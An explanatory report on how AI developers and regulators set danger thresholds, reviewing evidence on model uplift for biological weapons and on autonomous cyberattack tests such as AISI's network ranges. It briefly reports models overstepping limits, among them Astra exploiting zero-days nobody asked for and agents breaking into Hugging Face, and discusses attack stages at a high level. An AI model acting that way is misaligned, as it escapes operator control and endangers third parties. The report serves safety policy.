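The argument is ultimately about expected harm, but companies mostly set their thresholds by capability. Regulators have often used a third measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Type of threshold | What it limits | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Cheap to measure, even before training | Only loosely related to danger | Choosing which models to examine |
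| Capability | What a model can do | Easier to test than risk | Leaves out attackers and defences | Triggering safeguards or a delay |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Addresses the harm itself | Estimates are unreliable | Helping to set capability thresholds |

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, work out roughly which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then base most decisions on those capabilities. They found that companies tended to ask whether a capability *could* lead to disaster, but not how likely that was.

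The worked example shows how much can go wrong when a company skips the estimate of risk. The model in the example gives attackers a 0.25% chance of success. It would fall far short of Karnofsky's 10% tripwire, yet it adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. If a model did give all ten groups a 10% chance, there would be about one successful attack every year. (The comparison is rough. Karnofsky has a determined and reasonably able person in mind, while the ten groups could include some hopeless ones.)

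Other industries set risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

The AI model in the example would exceed all of these limits. With ten attempts a year, it adds 1.5 percentage points to the annual chance of an event that kills 100,000 people. Even with one attempt a decade, the added risk is 150 times the loosest limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair because such limits often apply to a single installation or tunnel, while people use an AI model worldwide. Still, a company that releases a frontier model has accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't written down a number.

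Few companies do write one down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity, because its thresholds contained no probabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that researchers so often measure uplift instead because they lack reliable estimates for rare, extreme events. Koessler and colleagues also want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. That seems right, although a company could easily take it as permission to ignore the estimates.

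Compute thresholds don't require such estimates. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, value them because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips, released in 2020, would take about a year at full speed to do that many. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

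Capable models can fall below both the EU and American compute thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but below the American one. According to Heim and Koessler, improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

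A developer can also use more computing on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or try many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that with enough extra computing at the time of use, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24. None of the training thresholds Ansari reviews covers this extra computing. Regulators can still reasonably use compute to decide which models to look at first, but it is a poor way to decide what safeguards those models need, and Heim and Koessler recommend against using it alone for that purpose.

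### Risk depends on more than the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most AI safety work wrongly treats safety as a property of the model. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes. For example, a request to find the flaws in a program might come from its maintainer or from a thief, and the same answer would help either. The amount of harm depends on who is asking, what other resources they have and how well the target is defended.

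The worked example supports this, since the same model adds 1,500 deaths a year or 15 depending on how many people attempt an attack. Defences outside the model can matter just as much. Karnofsky acknowledges that tight controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might stop even an attacker with unlimited expert advice. If so, better screening of DNA orders might reduce the risk while giving up less than a long delay to a useful model would.

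Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. This view is more practical because an AI company controls what its model will do and who can use it, but not how many terrorists there are or how quickly hospitals update their software.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies more strongly to thresholds that never change. A capability that is too dangerous to release today may be acceptable in two years if defences improve. The reverse may happen if more people start attempting attacks. A company should therefore be willing to move its thresholds in either direction and publish its reasons, so that outsiders can judge whether it acted on new evidence or for commercial convenience.

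### Withholding a model also withholds its benefits

The Frontier Model Forum notes that the biological skills that help scientists discover drugs could also make weapons easier to develop. In cybersecurity, defenders need to find the same software flaws as attackers. Karnofsky thinks a model with strong cyber capabilities might be at least as useful for defence as for attack, although this isn't assured, especially in the short run. An AI model can find a flaw in minutes, but getting every user to install the fix can take months.

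The benefits lost through a delay are also easy to overlook. Unlike the victims of an attack, the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier cannot be identified. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators use company revenue to measure benefits when weighing them against risks. For AI, that method would miss much of the value of basic scientific discoveries.

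A developer that holds a model back from general release can still give defenders early access, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. This works best where the defenders are easy to identify and can use a head start to repair their systems. It works less well in biology, where the benefits are spread across many laboratories and a defense such as a new vaccine can take years. Early access also tends to favor large, well-connected organizations. A small hospital without access has to wait for others to fix the software it relies on.

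### A gate at release can come too late

A check before release cannot prevent harm that happens before the check. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Thieves can also steal the weights of an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it. Holding a model back might even lengthen the period in which a company uses it privately and few outsiders can see what it does.

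The remedy is to do some of the checks earlier, as OpenAI does when it requires a review before internal deployment. The law is moving in this direction too. Ansari reports that the EU's AI Act covers AI systems used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how the Act's duties would apply to running a model day to day.

With earlier checks, a company has to decide on less evidence, because a partly trained model may not yet show abilities it will have later. Each pause for testing also slows the work. A check at release still comes in time to prevent misuse by the public, but it is much less useful against loss of control, which could begin on the company's own computers while the model is still in training.

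## Biological and chemical weapons

AI companies plan for two kinds of attacker. One has modest skills and wants to make an existing weapon, such as a known nerve agent or a naturally occurring pathogen. The other has money and trained scientists, and wants to create something worse. A model that explains established science well could help the novice a great deal while adding little to what a team of biologists already knows, so companies mostly assess the two risks separately.

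### Known weapons and novel weapons

People with few resources sometimes attempt mass murder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how a model could make such attempts far deadlier by raising novices to the level of experts. Anthropic expects that a novice would need sustained help, probably answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is a long process. The company admits that it can't be confident about this, and that someone might get much of the benefit from a single session that produced a good plan.

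Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones. It thinks an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to step in. A contagious disease, by contrast, spreads by itself. This order is sensible, but it means there is much less evidence about chemical weapons. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, two chemistry experts compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it the lowest possible score.

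For novel weapons, the feared outcome is a disease engineered to be worse than a natural pandemic. According to Anthropic's February report, a well-resourced group would have to try to create such a weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. The company considered each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". It still made the threat a priority because of the possible damage, and because it found it hard to imagine AI-assisted defences outweighing AI-assisted attacks in biology.

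The most likely groups of this kind work for governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. These programs already employ specialists, so a model might mainly speed up their work.

### Where the companies set their thresholds

| Company | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
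|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | The model can replace scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment |
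| Google | The model helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |

The companies' thresholds for known weapons measure different things. Anthropic's involves both producing and deploying a weapon. OpenAI's requires only that a novice be able to create the threat, so a model that helped someone make a dangerous substance, but not spread it, could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Google's refers to expected harm, which also depends on how many people attempt an attack.

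On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, saying the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". Under the February version, a model met the threshold if it could help moderately resourced teams, including ones with expert support, make weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. A model now meets it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

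The footnotes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) make the threshold for these weapons fairly concrete. The team using the AI might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the AI, it would have to recruit specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

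The new wording lowers the required harm from far more than COVID-19 caused to about as much. But it raises the required ability from helping experts to replacing them, and this second change affected an assessment almost immediately. In June, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

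That last admission would have been hard to reconcile with a finding that the model was below the threshold as worded in February. Anthropic had cleared its February model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the grounds that it could not provide uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. The company could reply that speeding up a team's work in general is different from helping it build something far worse than COVID-19. The new test is also more useful in some ways, since any good research tool gives experts significant help. But Anthropic's findings from before and after May are based on different tests.

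The change affected the label more than the safeguards. Anthropic still restricted the use of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 for dual-use biology research more tightly than it did for its weaker models.

### What an attacker has to do

An attack has several broad stages, and a model could help with some of them much more than with others.

| Stage | What it mostly depends on | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|
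| Forming a group and keeping it secret | Motive, money, trust | A little, by letting fewer people do the work |
| Planning | Knowledge | A great deal |
| Obtaining the agent or its ingredients | Access, and suppliers' checks | Some advice, but no materials |
| Production | Equipment and hands-on skill | Instructions and help when something goes wrong |
| Preparing and releasing the weapon | Rare know-how that is hard to practise in secret | Uncertain |

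The main dispute is over how much a chatbot can help a novice with the hands-on work. This work may depend on "tacit knowledge", the skills that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. A written protocol may leave out dozens of small things that an experienced technician does without thinking. If these matter a lot, a chatbot can't make a novice competent. If most failures instead come from mistakes that an adviser could spot in a photograph or a description, a chatbot could help considerably. Anthropic cites expert disagreement about this as one reason it is unsure how dangerous its models are.

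### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a rich private group can carry out a deadly chemical attack and still fail at mass production and at biological weapons. It had thousands of followers, some with advanced scientific training, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on weapons. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. But the plant it had built to produce sarin by the ton never worked properly, and its attempts in the early 1990s to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths.

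A modern AI model might have prevented some of these failures. Aum sprayed a strain of anthrax that doesn't cause disease, and a knowledgeable adviser could have warned the cult about the mistake. Other failures had little to do with knowledge. Aum's leaders were erratic and secretive, picked people for loyalty, and rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid. An AI model can do little about such problems, except perhaps by reducing the number of people needed.

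The anthrax letters of 2001 involved almost no organisation. Someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

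If the FBI was right about Ivins, one person with the right training and access could do what Aum couldn't despite all its money. This supports the worry that AI could raise novices to the level of experts. But Ivins also had a well-equipped laboratory and a supply of the material, neither of which a model can provide. The death toll was also far below any company's definition of a catastrophe, although the FBI put the damage at more than $1 billion, California's financial threshold for one.

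The two cases suggest that expertise is one of several barriers to biological attacks. Both involved anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, so they provide little evidence about contagious diseases.

### Models know more than most virologists, at least on tests

The best-known test of a model's biological knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed, and many include images. They are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties.

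Models had already outscored the virologists by early 2025. Anthropic reports scores of 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, and 48.3% for Opus 4.6, from a year later. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026, about the same as the two models before it, so the test may be losing its ability to measure further improvement.

These scores are easy to overinterpret. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". A model that outscores virologists on average can't necessarily teach a beginner to do a virologist's job. The Beam report also gives results only for questions without images, which excludes 172 of the 279 questions in the full set, so its scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

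*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested how much language models help novices with biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices who had only the internet. On a similar test about human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%.

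Novices with a chatbot therefore scored slightly above the virologists' average. Across all the tests, using a model raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. (The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, which is somewhat higher than the ratio of the accuracy scores.) The novices' virology score was also well below what Anthropic reports for models working alone. This suggests that novices fail to draw out some of what a model knows, although differences between versions of the test make this uncertain.

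The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a gap of similar size in a task closer to a real project. It reported in December 2025 that non-experts using a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Writing a feasible protocol doesn't show that someone could carry it out, but it is a higher standard than answering a test question correctly.

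### Help with planning

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. The internet group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, 2.53 times as high.

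The same trial gave ratios of 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, so the benefit grew quickly within a few months. Earlier studies had found very little benefit. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported that teams planning a biological attack did no better with a language model than without one. In the same month, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students and found small gains that weren't statistically significant. Those results were reasonable evidence about the models of 2023 but are almost no evidence about current ones.

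A score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of success, because a plan can get most things right and still not work. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin the attempt. The graders also assessed only the written plans, which nobody tried to carry out.

Anthropic had set a ratio of 2.8 as the level of concern, so Opus 4 was just below it. Because the internet group scored 25%, reaching 2.8 would have taken an average score of 70%. There is nothing special about that number, and Anthropic was right not to treat a near miss as reassurance. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. (The filters did not run on some contractors' traffic for the next eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported.)

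Anthropic has treated its stronger models the same way since. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the known-weapons threshold as "likely crossed". For Mythos 5.1, the company says only that it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether the model has crossed the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on two long tests that require a model to work through the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, both above Anthropic's 80% level of concern.

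It did worse on a test of designing DNA that would both function and escape the checks that DNA suppliers run. It satisfied all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic now doubts that this test is a good predictor of whether a design would work in reality and plans to drop it.

### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from a trial in which novices did the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

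Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. The first task was basic practice in measuring liquids. The next three (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus) formed the core of the process, and the last was a measurement exercise. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

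Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that either group did better, but if a model could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, the effect should have been obvious here.

The more detailed results are more favorable to the models. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. Their best estimate, from an analysis they chose after seeing the data, is that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical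 task. The plausible range is from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

Participants with models asked them an average of 23 questions a day, and 60% of these participants uploaded images. But the groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most useful resource, and heavier users of the models weren't clearly more successful at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that one would have helped.

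The models were weakest at DNA assembly, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with access to models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right items.

The participants had a free laboratory and a stocked storeroom, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total, and a determined attacker could spend much longer and work with others. Models might make more difference over six months, because the participants who had them were getting further than those who didn't, even when they didn't finish.

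### How much the newer models change

An obvious objection to the trial is that it tested old models. Hong and colleagues ran it between June and August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Much stronger models have appeared since. Any careful laboratory trial will have this problem, because it takes months to run and months to analyse.

The reply is strongest for the part of the trial where the models made factual errors. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scored below human experts on tests of handling DNA sequences and planning their assembly, but by February 2026 Anthropic's best model scored above them. A participant today would probably get fewer wrong sequences, and some who got stuck on that task might complete it.

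Models already scored higher than virologists on written tests when the trial began, but that advantage didn't carry over to the laboratory. Better scores on the same kind of test are therefore not good evidence that the laboratory results would be different now. If participants failed because they lacked manual skill, or because they didn't notice that something looked wrong and so never asked about it, a more knowledgeable model might not help them much.

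Recent models still make mistakes that a beginner can't catch. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 in September found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. Its first plans were too optimistic, and although it would readily correct them if a user objected, a novice wouldn't know when to object.

Based on these figures, the effect of 2025 models on a typical laboratory task was probably positive and probably less than threefold. The effect of late 2026 models is likely to be larger, but there is no public measurement of how much larger.

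A modest effect isn't necessarily a harmless one. In the invented example from the previous section, ten groups a year each have a 0.1% chance of killing 100,000 people. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add 400 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that removed 90% of the increase would prevent 360 of them, more than the 100 lives a year that the safeguards cost by slowing research. (An attack has many stages and the multiplier comes from single laboratory tasks, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

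### Replacing a world-class specialist

For novel weapons, the evidence comes mainly from experts who try to get useful help from a model and then rate it. In one of Anthropic's trials with Opus 4.6, people with PhD-level training had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic considered enough to rule out the danger.

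The results for Mythos 5.1 are less clear-cut. Biology experts rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. The median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and nobody gave it a 4. But the experts judged that most of the catastrophic scenarios they had developed with it were largely feasible.

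Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model.

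That result is in some tension with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce experts, because in this exercise it largely did. Anthropic could fairly reply that ordinary plant disease specialists are much easier to find than experts who number only a few hundred worldwide, and that a written plan leaves out the laboratory work. Still, the exercise suggests that models are becoming able to replace people with more specialized expertise.

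Anthropic bases its conclusion on the model's remaining weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to arrive at the same design regardless of how it was prompted. It built on users' assumptions without challenging them, so it gave poor answers when the questions were poor. It also sometimes misreported the findings of published studies. When Anthropic's science fellows used it to try to design a new or enhanced agent, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

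This evidence warrants caution. Most of the testers used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse, and the company suspects that this version was somewhat worse in these respects. Better prompting also reduced some of the problems. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that the decision depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. A small panel working for a limited time can show that a model is useful, but it can less easily rule out that a patient team could get more out of the model over several months.

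### AI-designed viruses and specialised models

Besides chatbots, the AI systems that matter in biology include models trained directly on genetic sequences or proteins. These models can predict what a sequence will do or propose new ones. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such a model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that society should build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates that AI can produce an effective weapon.

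The step from these viruses to a human pandemic is large. Viruses that infect bacteria are small and harmless to people, and a laboratory can test hundreds of them in a dish and keep the few that work. It can't do that with a human disease in people. The Arc team had also kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the model's training data.

These specialised models used to require expert users, but language models are changing that. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave Mythos 5.1 a task that it had previously given to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The task is to study a set of genetic sequences, predict how well others will work, and design better ones. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matches the top performers among the 57. In a second test, about the shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, Mythos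 5.1 made better predictions through its own reasoning than a simple use of a specialised protein model did.

A language model can now do much of the computing work that once needed a trained specialist, which probably widens the group of people who can use biological design tools. The effect is limited because someone still has to choose a sensible goal, recognise a bad result, and make and test the design in a laboratory. For now, competent biologists who lack programming skills are likely to gain the most. That makes these tools more relevant to developing novel weapons than to helping a novice copy a known one.

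### How often anyone tries

Serious attempts at biological mass murder are very rare. Besides Aum and the anthrax letters, the usual example is an American cult that contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984, making 751 people ill and killing nobody. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of unconventional weapons has become fantastical and that nightmare scenarios distort policy. They have a point, because it is much harder to say who would carry out a frightening attack than to describe one.

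But capable models could encourage more people to try. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Florida radio station WDBO reported that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. People do make such requests, but they didn't necessarily mean to hurt anyone, since a scientist studying how diseases evolve might ask something similar. We also can't tell from a handful of cases whether attempts are becoming more common.

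### How near each danger is

AI models are close to being able to help novices make known weapons, and they can probably already help with planning. A novice with a current model can get better answers than most virologists would give on a written test, and can produce a much better plan than with the internet alone. But nobody has shown that a novice can use a model to get through the physical work, and the one large trial of this found at most a modest benefit from 2025 models, so it would be wrong to conclude that anyone with a chatbot can now make a biological weapon. Developers are still right to act as if their best models have crossed the threshold for help with known weapons, because the missing evidence concerns the stage where a mistake would do the most harm.

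Frontier models are further from enabling novel weapons, though closer than they were at the start of 2026. Anthropic reports that a frontier model without safeguards can already speed up a well-resourced team. Models still fall short mainly in originality and judgement, which are hard to measure, so the gap could narrow without any test clearly showing it. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic limits the model's full biological abilities to organisations that apply for access. This is a reasonable precaution because the June and September judgements were so uncertain, even though the model hasn't officially crossed the threshold.

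## Cyberattack

Frontier safety frameworks focus on cyberattacks that disable something many people depend on, such as a power grid or a payment system, or that spread through so many organisations that the losses become a national problem. Most cybercrime is far too small to count as a catastrophe under any company's framework. A ransomware attack on a single firm, for example, may cost it millions of dollars without disrupting the rest of the economy.

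The damage from a cyberattack often depends more on the victim than on the attackers' skill. In February 2024, a ransomware gang used a stolen login to break into Change Healthcare, which processed a large share of American medical claims. Many hospitals and pharmacies couldn't bill insurers for weeks, a disruption that the same break-in at a furniture chain would not have caused. The parent company estimated that the attack cost it about $3 billion that year, three times California's financial threshold for a catastrophe.

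The gang didn't need AI for this attack. The worry is that AI will let many more people attempt such attacks and help them succeed against better-protected targets.

### What the cyber thresholds measure

An exploit is a program or method that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no update protects against it. A hardened target is a system whose owner has made it hard to attack, for example by installing updates promptly and limiting what each account can do.

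| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems without human help; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
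| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automate the whole compromise of a company-sized network protected by best practice |

The Google and Meta entries come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a survey of its members' rules. Google's threshold is the hardest to test directly because, like its threshold for weapons, it refers to expected harm. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds describe tasks that a laboratory can at least try to set up as tests.

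Even those definitions require a lot of judgement to apply. The Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement on what counts as best practice in security, so two companies could disagree about whether a network that a model broke into was hardened.

The Forum also found that most frameworks focus on attackers with little skill and rarely discuss expert, well-funded groups, which could do the most harm. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, investigators can trace three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure to hostile states. A model that doubled the output of a state's hackers might not cross a threshold written for novice attackers. Thresholds for fully automated attacks cover some of this risk, since states can use automation too.

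### Mythos Preview and the first complete network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs two main kinds of cyber test. In "capture the flag" exercises, which mostly test one skill at a time, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, the model has to string many steps together, as a real attacker would.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16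 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The Last Ones had no defenders and carried no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

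Both limits soon weakened. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't avoid the risk just by not training its models to hack.

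### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By August 7, it had warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Three and a half weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

One piece of evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can build exploits for flaws that others have already found. The score is hard to interpret because the model's training data may have included descriptions of the flaws. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code.

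According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's score fell to 39.0% on the private set, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. The private test better indicates how Astra would do on unfamiliar flaws. The drop may be partly due to Astra's familiarity with the public test and partly to the newer flaws being harder. But 39% is still high for V8, which professional researchers attack constantly because Google pays well for what they find. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for and used them in an exploit.

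Specialists then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. The browser attack gave Astra control of the underlying computer, and the operating system attack took it from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control.

These results clearly show the kind of ability that OpenAI's first Critical condition describes, but not the breadth it requires. The condition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI has described only a few, all of them widely used consumer or general-purpose software. No public result covers the software that runs a bank's payments, for example.

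*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside company Irregular, tested Astra on real software and hardware with challenges at four levels of difficulty. It found large gains with a clear limit.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty levels evidently don't track how difficult a challenge is for a model. Its score of zero at the highest level is more informative. Astra could do a lot of work that previously required a good professional, but it hadn't matched the best human specialists on the most difficult targets.

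### Zero Energy

The best test of OpenAI's second Critical condition, that a model given only a general goal can carry out a new attack on a hardened target, came in November with Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but left none in this one.

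AISI told each model to take administrative control of the computers in the company's research division and gave it no further guidance. The results are below, along with those from the earlier ranges.

| Model | Range | Complete solves | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
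| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but this run was not typical.

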